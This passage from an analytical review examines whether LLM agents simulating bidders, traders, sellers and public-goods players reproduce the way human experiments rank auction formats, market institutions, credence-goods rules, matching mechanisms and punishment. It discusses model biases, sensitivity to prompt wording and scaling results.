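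GPT-4o behaves much like this bidder. In *Engineering Simplicity*, 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans were to bid below value, and its bids averaged 82% and 88% of value. The same arithmetic largely explains Llama-3-8B's reversed order. Its second-price bids missed value by about 55% on average, and nearly all the misses were too low, so it bid roughly 45% of value. A bidder who also bid 45% of value in a first-price auction would miss the equilibrium bid by about 32%, and Llama-3-8B missed it by 38%.

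A third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, can show whether GPT-4o responds to the payment rule. In theory, bidders should bid a third more than their value when there are five of them, and twice their value when there are three. People come fairly close, with a SMAD of 7.7% in auctions of five, compared with 24.8% in first-price auctions. GPT-4o again bid 88% of its value, which is about 56% too low for its three-bidder auctions and would still be 34% too low with five bidders. The third-price auction is therefore harder than the first-price auction for GPT-4o, though much easier for people.

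Shah and colleagues leave the third-price auction out of the ranking because its human data come from auctions with five bidders, but their human figures for the private-value first- and second-price formats also come from five-bidder auctions. Including the third-price auction would lower GPT-4o's tau from 0.60 to about 0.47.

Knowing which auction format is harder to play may not help a seller choose the more profitable one. Engelmann and Wolfstetter recall that the founding theory of affiliated values ranked formats both by the seller's expected revenue and by how easy they are to play, and these rankings can differ. In the experiments behind the human figures, people bid 8 to 10% above value on average in sealed second-price auctions and only 1 to 2% above with an open clock, so the sealed version should earn the seller more. GPT-4o bids too low in the sealed version and almost exactly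 at value with the clock, so in the simulation the clock should earn more. The simulation correctly identifies the sealed auction as harder, but a seller who trusted it would probably pick the less profitable format.

Difficulty also predicts welfare poorly. If every bidder bids 60% of their value, their errors are large, but the item still goes to the bidder who values it most.

The match is also less certain than its statistics suggest. Shah and colleagues redrew the simulated bids and the human reconstructions 2,000 times, and GPT-4o's tau was positive every time. But every redraw used the same five formats, and a random ordering of five formats would reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. Claude and Gemini each have only 46 usable bids in the one clock format that counts for them. The larger samples are also effectively smaller than they look, because *Engineering Simplicity*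 found that about 40% of the models' sealed-bid plans were exact copies of another plan for the same value.

On the human side, the weak point is the first-price figure, which is at the top of the ranking. The reconstruction puts 75% of first-price bids in the group centred on the equilibrium bid. But according to the notes on its uncertainty, human bids "sit essentially at value", which would be 25% above equilibrium with five bidders and would leave the winner with no profit. If the first description is right, the 24.8% may greatly overstate how difficult people find first-price auctions.

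First-price bids also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports simulated first-price auctions with two bidders and two opening texts for the prompt. With one text, the bidders often bid well below value and made an average profit of 11.5% of the value, while with the other they bid almost the full value and made 0.6%. Shah and colleagues used one standard instruction throughout, so their first-price results could change with a different one.

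### Whether stronger models are more like people

The three models that reproduced the human order date from August 2024 to February 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. *Engineering Simplicity* tested four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in second-price auctions. Under the standard description, their bids differed from the value by three cents on average. Their errors are too small to show a designer which format will confuse people.

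Language model agents still make mistakes, but not where people do. One rewording of the second-price rule describes the highest rival bid as the bidder's "price to win". An experiment with people found no reliable effect from a description of this kind. With the rewording, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bidding to an average error of $8.70, mostly because it derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A designer who tested the rewording on Claude Sonnet 5 would have rejected a change that is harmless for people.

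By contrast, a much broader study, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), found that models trained with more computation were steadily better at predicting people's responses. It tested 85 models trained on the same web text with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The models predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey, their choices in psychology experiments, and their later answers in a study that has followed Americans since 1986. Predictions improved on all three tasks, and the fitted trend explained 97% of the variation between models for the experiments, 88% for the long-running study and 85% for the survey.

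Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see how far these gains would go, and the results varied widely. They estimate that accuracy on one experiment on learning from rewards would rise from 72% to 90% with about 40 times more computation, but that another five percentage points on the long-running study would take more than 1,000 times more computation. General ability accounted for 60% of the differences in how well models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6% for Pakistanis', probably because the training text contains much less about Pakistan.

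At least a third of the psychology experiments showed no sign that scale alone would help, including those on choices involving risk and those on games in which the reward for one option gives a clue about the others. Ziems and colleagues also trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on human choices, and the larger ones did no better on these two kinds of task. The failure on risk matters for auctions because dislike of risk is a standard explanation of why people bid so high under first-price rules.

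The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different skills. Ziems and colleagues used base models, which have learned only to continue text, before any training as assistants. Each model received a record of a person's earlier choices and had to predict the next one, so doing well required predicting people's mistakes. The simulated bidders were assistants told to maximize profit, and following that instruction well means avoiding mistakes. The scaling study also has no interaction between participants, so it leaves open whether larger models would make better simulated bidders, even if told to imitate people.

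Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* that, beyond a certain point, models that judge games more accurately judge them less like people do. They asked more than 450 people and several models to judge how fair 121 board games were, before anyone had played them. Most of the games were new variants of noughts and crosses, so the models could not have memorized the answers. From GPT-4 through o1 to o3, OpenAI's models came closer to both the correct answers and the human ones. GPT-5 came closer still to the correct answers but moved away from the human ones. The people's judgments explained 62% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 71% for o3 and 82% for GPT-5. Until a model reaches roughly human skill, improving makes it more like people because it at least comes to understand the game, but after that every further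 improvement removes a mistake that people make.

The same gap appears in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is zero. People's first guesses average about 37, but leading models guessed about 18 in a study cited in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) notes that models also divide money more fairly and cooperate more often than people, so they are not simply more calculating. It adds that these differences persist across model generations and prompts.

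Reasoning doesn't necessarily fix a simulation whose failure has another cause. In Andric (2026), *Diversity Without Fidelity*, five simulated negotiators had fifteen turns to agree on a regulation. Without structured memory of the negotiation, they failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs, whether or not the models reasoned first. They usually agreed when they wrote their own running notes.

Strong models can be hard to instruct to play like ordinary people. Collins and colleagues could instruct o3 to play closer to the optimum, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to imitate a novice. The effects of personality instructions are also hard to control. A bidder's attitude to risk should make no difference in a second-price auction, since bidding one's value is best either way. But in *Engineering Simplicity*, telling models to be risk-averse increased their average underbidding in these auctions from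 $2.67 to $4.71, and telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek risk made it overbid by $8.40.

Shah and colleagues advise designers to check that each model reproduces known human orders before using it on new designs, and to look for agreement among several models. In their data, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3-8B fail the first check. GPT-4o passes it but would then have misjudged the third-price auction.

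## Markets and expert services: where the order shifts with the model

In most markets, unlike in an ordinary auction, sellers make choices as well as buyers. The rules must therefore also settle who names a price, who responds, and how a buyer finds a seller. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the traders the same and changed only these rules.

His market has four buyers and four sellers, and each can trade one unit per period. The item is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and costs the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only divides this surplus between them. The maximum total surplus is 120, reached when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers. Efficiency is the share of this maximum that the traders realize. The top two buyers and sellers already produce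 115, so the third trade adds only 5.

### Five sets of rules for one market

In a call market, every trader submits one sealed offer. A program ranks the buyers' bids from the highest down and the sellers' asks from the lowest up, and pairs them off until the next bid is below the next ask. If the buyers bid 80, 75, 66 and 45 and the sellers ask 40, 50, 66 and 90, the first three pairs trade.

In a posted-offer market, each seller posts a take-it-or-leave-it price, as in a shop, and each buyer chooses one seller or passes. The buyers choose at the same time, so two may pick the same seller, and then only one of them can buy. A posted-bid market reverses the roles, with buyers posting prices and sellers choosing among them.

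In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs each buyer with a random seller. Each names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

Most stock exchanges use a continuous double auction, in which bids and asks stay on display and a trader can accept one or post a new one. In Chupilkin's version, traders arrive in random order and each acts once per period.

He ran ten markets of five periods for each model under each set of rules. The models saw their own value or cost and the results of earlier periods. The table gives efficiency in percent.

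| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted-bid market | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

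The call market has the highest average and the best worst case, but the rest of the order varies by model. Claude does best in the double auction, by almost 18 points. Gemini does worst there and second best in bilateral bargaining. The rankings from the other three models are similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.6 to 0.8 for each pair, but tau between Gemini's ranking and theirs is 0 or −0.2. Gemini also accounts for nearly all of the average gap between the top two designs. Without it, the call market leads the double auction by only 84.8% to 83.6%.

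Gemini's bargaining score is close to the maximum the rules allow. Random pairing often matches a buyer willing to pay a lot with a high-cost seller, so efficiency would average only about 84% even if every pair that could gain from trading did so. Gemini's traders must therefore have made generous offers. Their failure in the double auction is harder to explain, because Chupilkin analyses the four models' offers only in aggregate. Overall, both buyers and sellers held out for more in the double auction than in the call market.

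### What people do under similar rules

Economists tested these institutions with human traders decades ago. Smith, Williams, Bratton and Vannoni (1982), in *Competitive Market Institutions*, compared double auctions with several kinds of sealed-bid market. The double auction generally realized more of the possible gains from trade than a market with a single round of sealed offers, the kind closest to Chupilkin's call market. Ketcham, Smith and Williams (1984), in *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions*, found that posted offers led to higher prices and lower efficiency than a double auction.

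The simulated averages match the human results in the second comparison but not in the first. Claude matches them in both, the two GPT models only for posted offers, and Gemini in neither. How well a pretest on a single model matched the human results would therefore have depended on which model the designer chose.

The simulations also get the division of the gains wrong. When people trade, posted prices tend to favour sellers if sellers set them. In Chupilkin's simulations, buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted prices (posted-offer markets) and 14.3% when buyers did (posted-bid markets), so whichever side named the price gave most of the gains away. A regulator who relied on these simulations to protect buyers would have sellers set the prices, but the human evidence suggests that this would favour sellers.

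These comparisons are loose because the human experiments used different values and costs and gave traders more practice. Chupilkin ran no human sessions and warns against reading his results as facts about human markets.

### What the single turn costs

Chupilkin's double auction also gives traders only one turn per period, so they cannot revise an offer, whereas human traders in a double auction can bid, wait and bid again. Suppose the buyer who values the item at 100 arrives first and bids 25, which no seller can accept without a loss. In a laboratory market, the buyer would soon raise the bid. Here the buyer is out for the period, and the other traders can achieve a surplus of at most 85, or 71% of the maximum.

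This restriction does not hurt the call market, where each trader normally makes only one offer. It could therefore fully explain why GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini do 9 and 12 points worse in the double auction than in the call market. If so, their disagreement with the human order comes from the program rather than from how the models trade. But the restriction does not explain Gemini's 35.2%, since GPT-5 reached 89.1% under the same rule.

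In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) ran a double auction in which traders had repeated turns, but replaced people with programs that made random offers. The programs did not learn, plan or try to make a profit. Their only restriction was that buyers could not bid above value and sellers could not ask below cost. Their markets still came close to 100% efficiency, about as high as markets of human traders. If traders keep making offers, a high bid eventually meets a low ask. The traders with the most to gain make the widest range of offers, so they tend to trade.

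Random traders would do far worse with only one offer each. Chupilkin's program enforces the same restriction, since it corrects any bid above value or ask below cost. Suppose that bids in his bilateral bargaining were spread evenly between 0 and the buyer's value v, and asks evenly between the seller's cost c and 100. The chance that a pair trades would then be

(v − c)² / (2v(100 − c)).

For the best pair, with v = 100 and c = 30, this is 35%. Efficiency would average about 18% over all pairings. The language models scored between 33% and 81%, so most of the efficiency in this institution comes from the traders' choices, whereas in an ordinary double auction most of it comes from the rules.

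High efficiency in a double auction with repeated turns is weak evidence that simulated traders behave like people, because random offers achieve it too. Prices are a better test, because people's prices settle from one round to the next as they learn what others will accept, while random traders start each round afresh.

### Smith's 1962 market with 2026 models

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) measured both prices and efficiency in a copy of the best-known market experiment, which Vernon Smith published in 1962. The eleven buyers' values run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and so do the eleven sellers' costs. At $2.00, equal numbers of buyers and sellers are willing to trade. No trader knows this price, but Smith's human traders found it within a few rounds.

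In each round, the program called on the simulated traders at random up to 300 times, or about 14 turns each, and a new offer had to improve on the best one standing. Struski and colleagues ran a five-round market ten times with each of three models. The table gives price dispersion, the typical distance of prices from $2.00 as a percentage of $2.00. The human figures come from one of Smith's sessions.

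| Round | People | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 28.1 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, shows a clear human-like decline, and its final level is about the same as the people's starting level. It was also the most efficient model, with its efficiency rising from 79% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. Efficiency ranged from 58% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36% to 67% for GPT-5.4. The comparison has no efficiency figure for Smith's traders, so the claim that people did better is based on their prices. But Gode and Sunder's random traders did better than all three models in markets of the same general kind.

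The larger models score low because of how they haggle. Most of their improvements were a single cent, the smallest step that would give them the best offer. GPT-5.4's traders rarely accepted an offer until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed, and rounds often ended before that happened. They averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. Five well-chosen trades would have realized the whole surplus, because the sixth trade in Smith's design is between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00, so it adds nothing. Gemini's traders accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers haggled like GPT-5.4's, but nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, which brought bids and asks together.

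Struski and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might have finished if it had been given more turns. The limit on turns is therefore another programming choice that can change the ranking of institutions. A model that haggles by the cent misses trades in a double auction with a deadline, but the same habit does no harm in a call market, which doesn't allow haggling.

Struski and colleagues do not conclude that smaller models make better traders in general, and Chupilkin found that GPT-5 was more efficient than GPT-5 mini under all five of his sets of rules. In an earlier replication of Smith's experiment with older models, Jia and Yuan (2024) found no convergence.

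### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

A driver who takes a faulty car to a garage usually can't tell which repair it needs, and may not know afterwards whether the mechanic did the right one. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take the seller's word. Medical treatment and legal advice are other examples.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a game based on this problem, played by 936 students. In car-repair terms, a fault is equally likely to be minor or major. A minor repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only a minor fault, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes either. A working car is worth 10 to the customer. The seller first posts a price for each repair. The customer then decides, without knowing the fault, whether to enter or to stay out and receive 1.6. The seller learns what is wrong only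 after the customer has decided.

The seller can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is doing a minor repair for a major fault, so the customer pays but the car is still broken. Overtreatment is doing a major repair for a minor fault. Overcharging is doing a minor repair but charging for a major one.

Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of four conditions. Liability requires the seller to fix the fault, and verifiability requires the seller to charge for the repair actually done. Reputation lets customers recognise sellers they have used before. Competition lets each customer choose among four sellers instead of facing one at random. Each group of four customers and four sellers played 16 rounds.

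Theory predicts that verifiability will work as well as liability. If a seller posts prices of 3 and 7, both repairs bring a profit of 1, and the seller has no reason to do the wrong one. Customers should therefore insist on prices that give equal profits. In practice, without competition, sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time. They most often posted 6 and 8, which make the minor repair twice as profitable as the major one.

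Without competition or reputation, efficiency was 18% with neither rule, 16% with verifiability and 84% with liability. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did little to reduce cheating. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that liability has a "crucial" effect, verifiability "at best a minor" one, and reputation little influence.

### The same game with GPT-5.1

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the competitive version with GPT-5.1 as all four sellers and all four customers. The sellers' prompt either gave no objective or told them to maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximize the joint payoff of seller and customer.

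The simulation included liability only in single-round markets. With liability, every customer entered under all four prompts. With neither rule, customers entered only when the sellers aimed at the joint payoff and charged very little. Liability therefore matters most in the simulation, as it does with people, but the simulation exaggerates what happens without it. Human customers with no protection and no choice of seller still entered 45% of the time. Matching the human result on liability is also an easy test, since the rule itself forbids the most harmful kind of cheating.

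For the other rules, Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition and compared them with the human results. They state that verifiability "consistently and strongly improves market efficiency for human subjects" but not for the agents, and that the effects of verifiability and reputation often reverse. The claim about human subjects holds only under competition, where verifiability raises efficiency from 13% to 34% without reputation and from 14% to 46% with it. Without competition, verifiability did not significantly help people. Reputation had only a small effect on people, and Dulleck and colleagues found that adding it to competition did not significantly change efficiency.

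The simulated half of the claim has a more serious problem. The published averages imply that the share of customers with a major fault was not the 50% the design called for. Sellers with no objective and neither rule gave almost every customer a minor repair, so a customer's car worked afterwards only if the fault was minor. Customers who entered paid 4.66 and ended up 1.61 ahead on average. Since a working car is worth 10, the repair must have succeeded for (4.66 + 1.61) / 10, or 63% of them, which means only about 37% had a major fault. With verifiability, the same calculation gives 60%.

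Customers did not know their fault when they chose, so their choices cannot explain the difference. Chance cannot explain it either if the program drew each fault separately, because hundreds of draws would come out much closer to half. But the repeated runs may have shared some draws. Whatever the cause, a market with many major faults and dishonest sellers looks inefficient under any rules. Applied to the human averages, the same calculation gives 48% or 49% major faults, close to the expected half.

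We can roughly correct for this by keeping the observed rates of entry and cheating and assuming that half the faults are major. The table gives efficiency in percent, first as Erlei and Meub report it and then with this even mix of faults.

| Rules, with competition | People | No objective: reported | No objective: even mix | Self-interested: reported | Self-interested: even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
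| Neither | 13 | 47 | 25 | 50 | 21 |
| Reputation | 14 | 78 | 36 | 19 | 25 |
| Verifiability | 34 | 9 | 31 | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 46 | 50 | 32 | 35 | 32 |

With an even mix, most of the reversals disappear. In the reported figures, verifiability cuts the efficiency of self-interested sellers from 50% to 20%, and reputation cuts it to 19%. With the even mix, both rules raise efficiency, and the four designs rank in the same order as they do with people. A designer who relied on the reported figures for self-interested sellers would choose neither rule and lose 33 points of efficiency with people. The corrected figures would lead the designer to the best design. The correction is approximate, because customers who met more major faults might have entered less often. Several corrected figures are also close together.

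Sellers with no objective still lead to the wrong choice. Reputation alone ranks first for them in both columns, but choosing it loses 32 points with people. The two prompts that ask sellers to consider the customer do not reproduce the human order, with or without the correction. Those sellers were honest about most major faults and reached 75% to 95% efficiency under every set of rules, so the rules had little left to improve.

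Even where the simulated order matches the human one, the mechanism differs. Verifiability helped people partly because sellers cheated less. Undertreatment fell from 73% to 53% of major faults, and from 64% to 36% when customers could recognise sellers. Self-interested GPT-5.1 sellers undertreated at least 97% of major faults in all four conditions. Their markets improved only because prices fell and more customers entered, with the share entering rising from 67% to 89% without reputation. The benefit was therefore smaller, at about 7 to 9 points compared with 21 to 32 points with people. These sizes are only roughly comparable, because a human seller with no customers received 1.6 for the round and a simulated one received nothing.

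A rule that works by rewarding honest sellers needs a mix of honest and dishonest ones. In the least protected human market, 27% of sellers gave the right repair in all 16 rounds. GPT-5.1 sellers cheated almost always or almost never, depending on the prompt, so a market of identical agents lacks that mix. GPT-5.1 customers also bought from whoever was cheapest, which concentrated purchases among fewer sellers. When the prompt gave no objective, sellers with any customers served about three on average, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets.

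### Matching without prices

Schools, hospitals and nurseries often allocate places without prices. Applicants rank their choices, and a fixed procedure called a matching mechanism assigns the places. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared five such mechanisms with free negotiation, using agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. The researchers ran each combination of mechanism, model, preferences and setting 100 times.

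The best-known mechanism is deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, which may displace someone a school was keeping. This continues until nobody has an application left to make. No applicant can gain by submitting a false list. If everyone ranks honestly, the result is also stable, meaning no applicant and school would both prefer each other to their current matches.

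In the simulations, deferred acceptance produced a stable result at least 86% of the time in every setting. Negotiation did so at most 60% of the time when the program paired agents for conversation at random. It worked better when applicants chose whom to approach, and with some simple sets of preferences it was almost always stable. Another mechanism, in which applicants choose in random order, was efficient for the applicants in at least 99% of runs, meaning that no applicant could have had a better place without another having a worse one.

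Hoshino and colleagues have a human benchmark for honesty, but none for stability, efficiency or negotiation. The benchmark comes from a laboratory experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, because Hoshino and colleagues copied its instructions for two mechanisms. These were deferred acceptance and a version of it adjusted to give applicants better places. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant sometimes displaces someone else by provisionally taking a place at a school, then loses that place too. The adjusted version finds these cases, removes the school from the first applicant's list and runs the procedure again. In principle, applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under this version.

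People did not behave as theory predicts. In the two sets of preferences where such gains were possible, about 55% submitted honest lists under deferred acceptance and about 70% under the adjusted version. The models averaged 95% and 87%, so they were more honest than people under both mechanisms, but the order of the two mechanisms was reversed. Some models also named the mechanisms and their best strategies in their reasoning, though the prompts had mentioned neither, so they were probably drawing on published theory that most human participants have never read. A designer who used this simulation to choose the mechanism with the most honest lists would pick deferred acceptance, although people were about 15 percentage points more honest under the adjusted version.

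## Public goods and sanctions: whether cooperation carries over

In a well-designed market, traders who look after themselves also increase the total gains. Other institutions have to work when self-interest and the common good conflict. For example, farmers who share an irrigation canal all benefit when someone clears it, but each would rather leave the work to the others. Economists study this conflict with the public goods game.

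In the usual version, four players each receive 20 coins per round and decide how many to put in a common pot. Each coin in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it produces 1.6 coins in total but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. A player who gives c coins ends the round with

20 − c + 0.4 × (all coins in the pot).

Each player ends with 32 coins if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. If one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. A player earns 0.6 more for every coin kept, whatever the others do.

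### The order that people produce

People typically give about half their coins in the first round and less in each later one. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people will give if others do but want to give somewhat less than them. Giving can therefore fall sharply even if nobody sets out to exploit anyone. If every player gives 80% of the previous round's average, a group that averages 10 coins in the first round gives 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth.

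A common remedy adds a second stage to each round. Players see what each person gave and can pay 1 coin to remove 3 from someone else. A player who keeps all 20 coins gains 12, and four of these 3-coin deductions cancel that gain. Punishing costs coins and earns nothing, so selfish players would never do it. But Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily, and more heavily the further the free riders' contributions fall below the group's standard. In the human results that Teo uses as a benchmark, final-round contributions average about 3 coins without punishment and 15 with it.

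People also come to prefer sanctions when they can choose. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, participants decided each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Many avoided sanctions at first, but by the end 92.9% were in the sanctioning group.

A simulation should therefore rank the game with punishment above the game without it, at least by the last round, and agents that can choose between the two should move towards the one with punishment.

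### Right in round one, wrong by round ten

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tests language models on this game and four other kinds: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, bargaining games, a number-choosing game, and a game in which 24 agents try to agree on a name. The benchmark, called SILICA, covers twelve open-weight (downloadable) models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Most of the models played each repeated game 30 times.

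In the public goods game, the human benchmark is a contribution of 10 coins in the first round and 3 in the tenth. A model matched the benchmark if the 90% confidence interval for its average contribution lay within 2 coins of the human figure. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched the benchmark in the first round, but none did in the tenth. Seven gave more in the tenth round than in the first, three gave the same amount, and only Qwen3-32B gave less, going from 3 coins to none.

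Even the first-round match is weak evidence, because half of 20 is an obvious answer for anyone asked to name an amount, and three of the eight matching models gave virtually the same average in every run. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that imitates conditional cooperators, and it matched human play over the whole game better than the models did. Its contributions fell from 9.6 coins to 1.4, close to the human pattern at the start and the end.

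SILICA also compares rules by having the models play with and without punishment. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 10.6 coins. Most models bought punishment readily, and those that spent the most on it also had the largest falls in contributions. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. That may be right, but the correlation across models would also appear if falling contributions led agents to punish more.

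Four of the eleven models gave at least 97% of their coins in the last round without any threat of punishment, which left little room for sanctions to increase giving. A designer who pretested sanctions on one of these models would see little or no benefit, even if the same sanctions would help people cooperate.

### Errors that add up

Teo found a similar reversal in six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The table gives the average contribution in the final round, out of 20 coins.

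| | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

All six model sizes wrongly rank the rule without punishment above the rule with it. Simulated contributions are 5 to 13 coins too high without punishment and 2 to 8 coins too low with it. Because these errors have opposite signs, they add up when the two rules are compared, instead of cancelling as shared errors would. A designer who trusted any of the six models would reject punishment and give up about 12 coins per person in final contributions.

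Welfare depends on punishment as well as contributions, because each punishment point destroys 4 coins, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. An extra contribution of 12.2 coins from each player makes everyone about 7.3 coins better off, so punishment raises welfare in the final round only if players assign fewer than about 1.8 points each. In SILICA, the median was 2.5 points per agent per round, which destroys 10 coins. A simulation that exaggerates how much people punish could therefore rank the rules incorrectly on welfare even if it predicted contributions correctly.

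Part of the problem is that, in three of the six model sizes, agents who gave more received more punishment. People sometimes punish generous players too, and sanctions work less well in societies where this is more common. Human free riders can do it to take revenge on generous players who punished them. But two of the three models already targeted generous players in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors, as people usually do, but its contributions still did not rise.

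The results also depend on the word used for the sanction in the prompt. Teo changed the word but kept the sanction's cost and effect the same. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions were 10.7 coins with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points". That gap of 4.8 coins is twice the largest effect of adding punishment in the table. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 16.0 coins with "fee", slightly more than without sanctions, so changing one word was enough to restore the pattern seen in humans, who contribute more with sanctions than without. The amounts of punishment are also uncertain, because the program recorded a zero whenever it could not read an agent's reply.

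### Rules that work through experience

These results support a general argument against choosing such rules in simulation. Some rules change behaviour as soon as players read them, while others work mainly through what happens between rounds. Without punishment, people give less as they see others giving less. Punishment takes coins from free riders, which gives them a reason to change. Suppose people's contributions start at 12 coins under rule A and fall steadily to 4, while under rule B they start at 10 and rise steadily to 15. B is better over the whole game, averaging 12.5 coins to A's 8. Agents that start with the same contributions as people but never adjust them would give 12 under A and 10 under B in every round, so a designer relying on the simulation would choose A.

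The agents in Teo's study are close to this case. Human contributions fell by 0.91 coins per round in the St. Gallen sample of 96 people, while the models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 coins per round, depending on model size. Across 360 combinations of model size, prompt and other settings, the models' steepest fall was 0.63 coins per round.

Teo also asked the agents how much they would give if the others gave a stated amount. For each extra coin from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on the sampling temperature (which controls how random its replies are), while human conditional cooperators give 0.5 to 0.7 more. Teo concludes that the model responds to others much as people do but does not update its response as the game goes on. The slope alone is not enough to establish this, because contributions fall only if players want to give less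 than the others' current average. For example, an agent that gives 4 coins plus 60% of the others' average has a slope of 0.6, but a group of such agents that starts at 10 coins each stays there, because 4 + 6 = 10. Telling whether the model fails to learn or is simply more generous would require its whole response, including what it gives when others give nothing.

One could reply that a designer choosing a rule doesn't need simulated agents who learn as people do, or otherwise resemble them, as long as the group averages rank the rules correctly. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for and against this view in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They copied a large human experiment in which participants were placed in a network and chose each round whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of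 them. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 each, and two who both defected earned nothing from each other. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

The researchers tried nine open-weight models on one network and kept the one whose average cooperation rate was closest to the human average, a version of Meta's Llama 4. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it does with people. But its agents varied too little. On the network used to select the model, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage points for the agents and 17 for people.

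Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared four conditions that differed in who meets whom, which is part of an institution's rules. The study was not designed to rank institutions, but it allows a small test of whether their ranking carries over. People were placed either in a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, or in an uneven network, where they had between 2 and 16. In each, links either stayed fixed or changed at random every round. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

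| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven, fixed links | 40.5 | 31.4 |
| Lattice, fixed links | 36.8 | 29.1 |
| Uneven, changing links | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Lattice, changing links | 29.2 | 23.8 |

The simulation ranks four of the six pairs correctly, a Kendall's tau of 0.33. Its top choice, the uneven network with changing links, would produce 8.3 percentage points less cooperation among people than the best condition. People cooperated more with fixed links in both networks, but Llama 4 did so only in the lattice. Fixed links let players respond to how a neighbour treated them before, so the simulation again fails on a rule that works through experience. The evidence is weak, because human cooperation rates next to each other in the ranking differ by only 3 to 5 points and players in a network influence each other. But it shows that a simulation's average cooperation can follow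 the human trend over time even when it ranks the conditions poorly.

Averages also hide the individuals whom some rules target. Three players who give 12 coins and one who gives 4 have the same average as four players who give 10, but only the first group has a free rider to punish. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, the ups and downs of cooperation in the fixed networks became more like those among humans, but the agents' responses to their neighbours still differed from people's.

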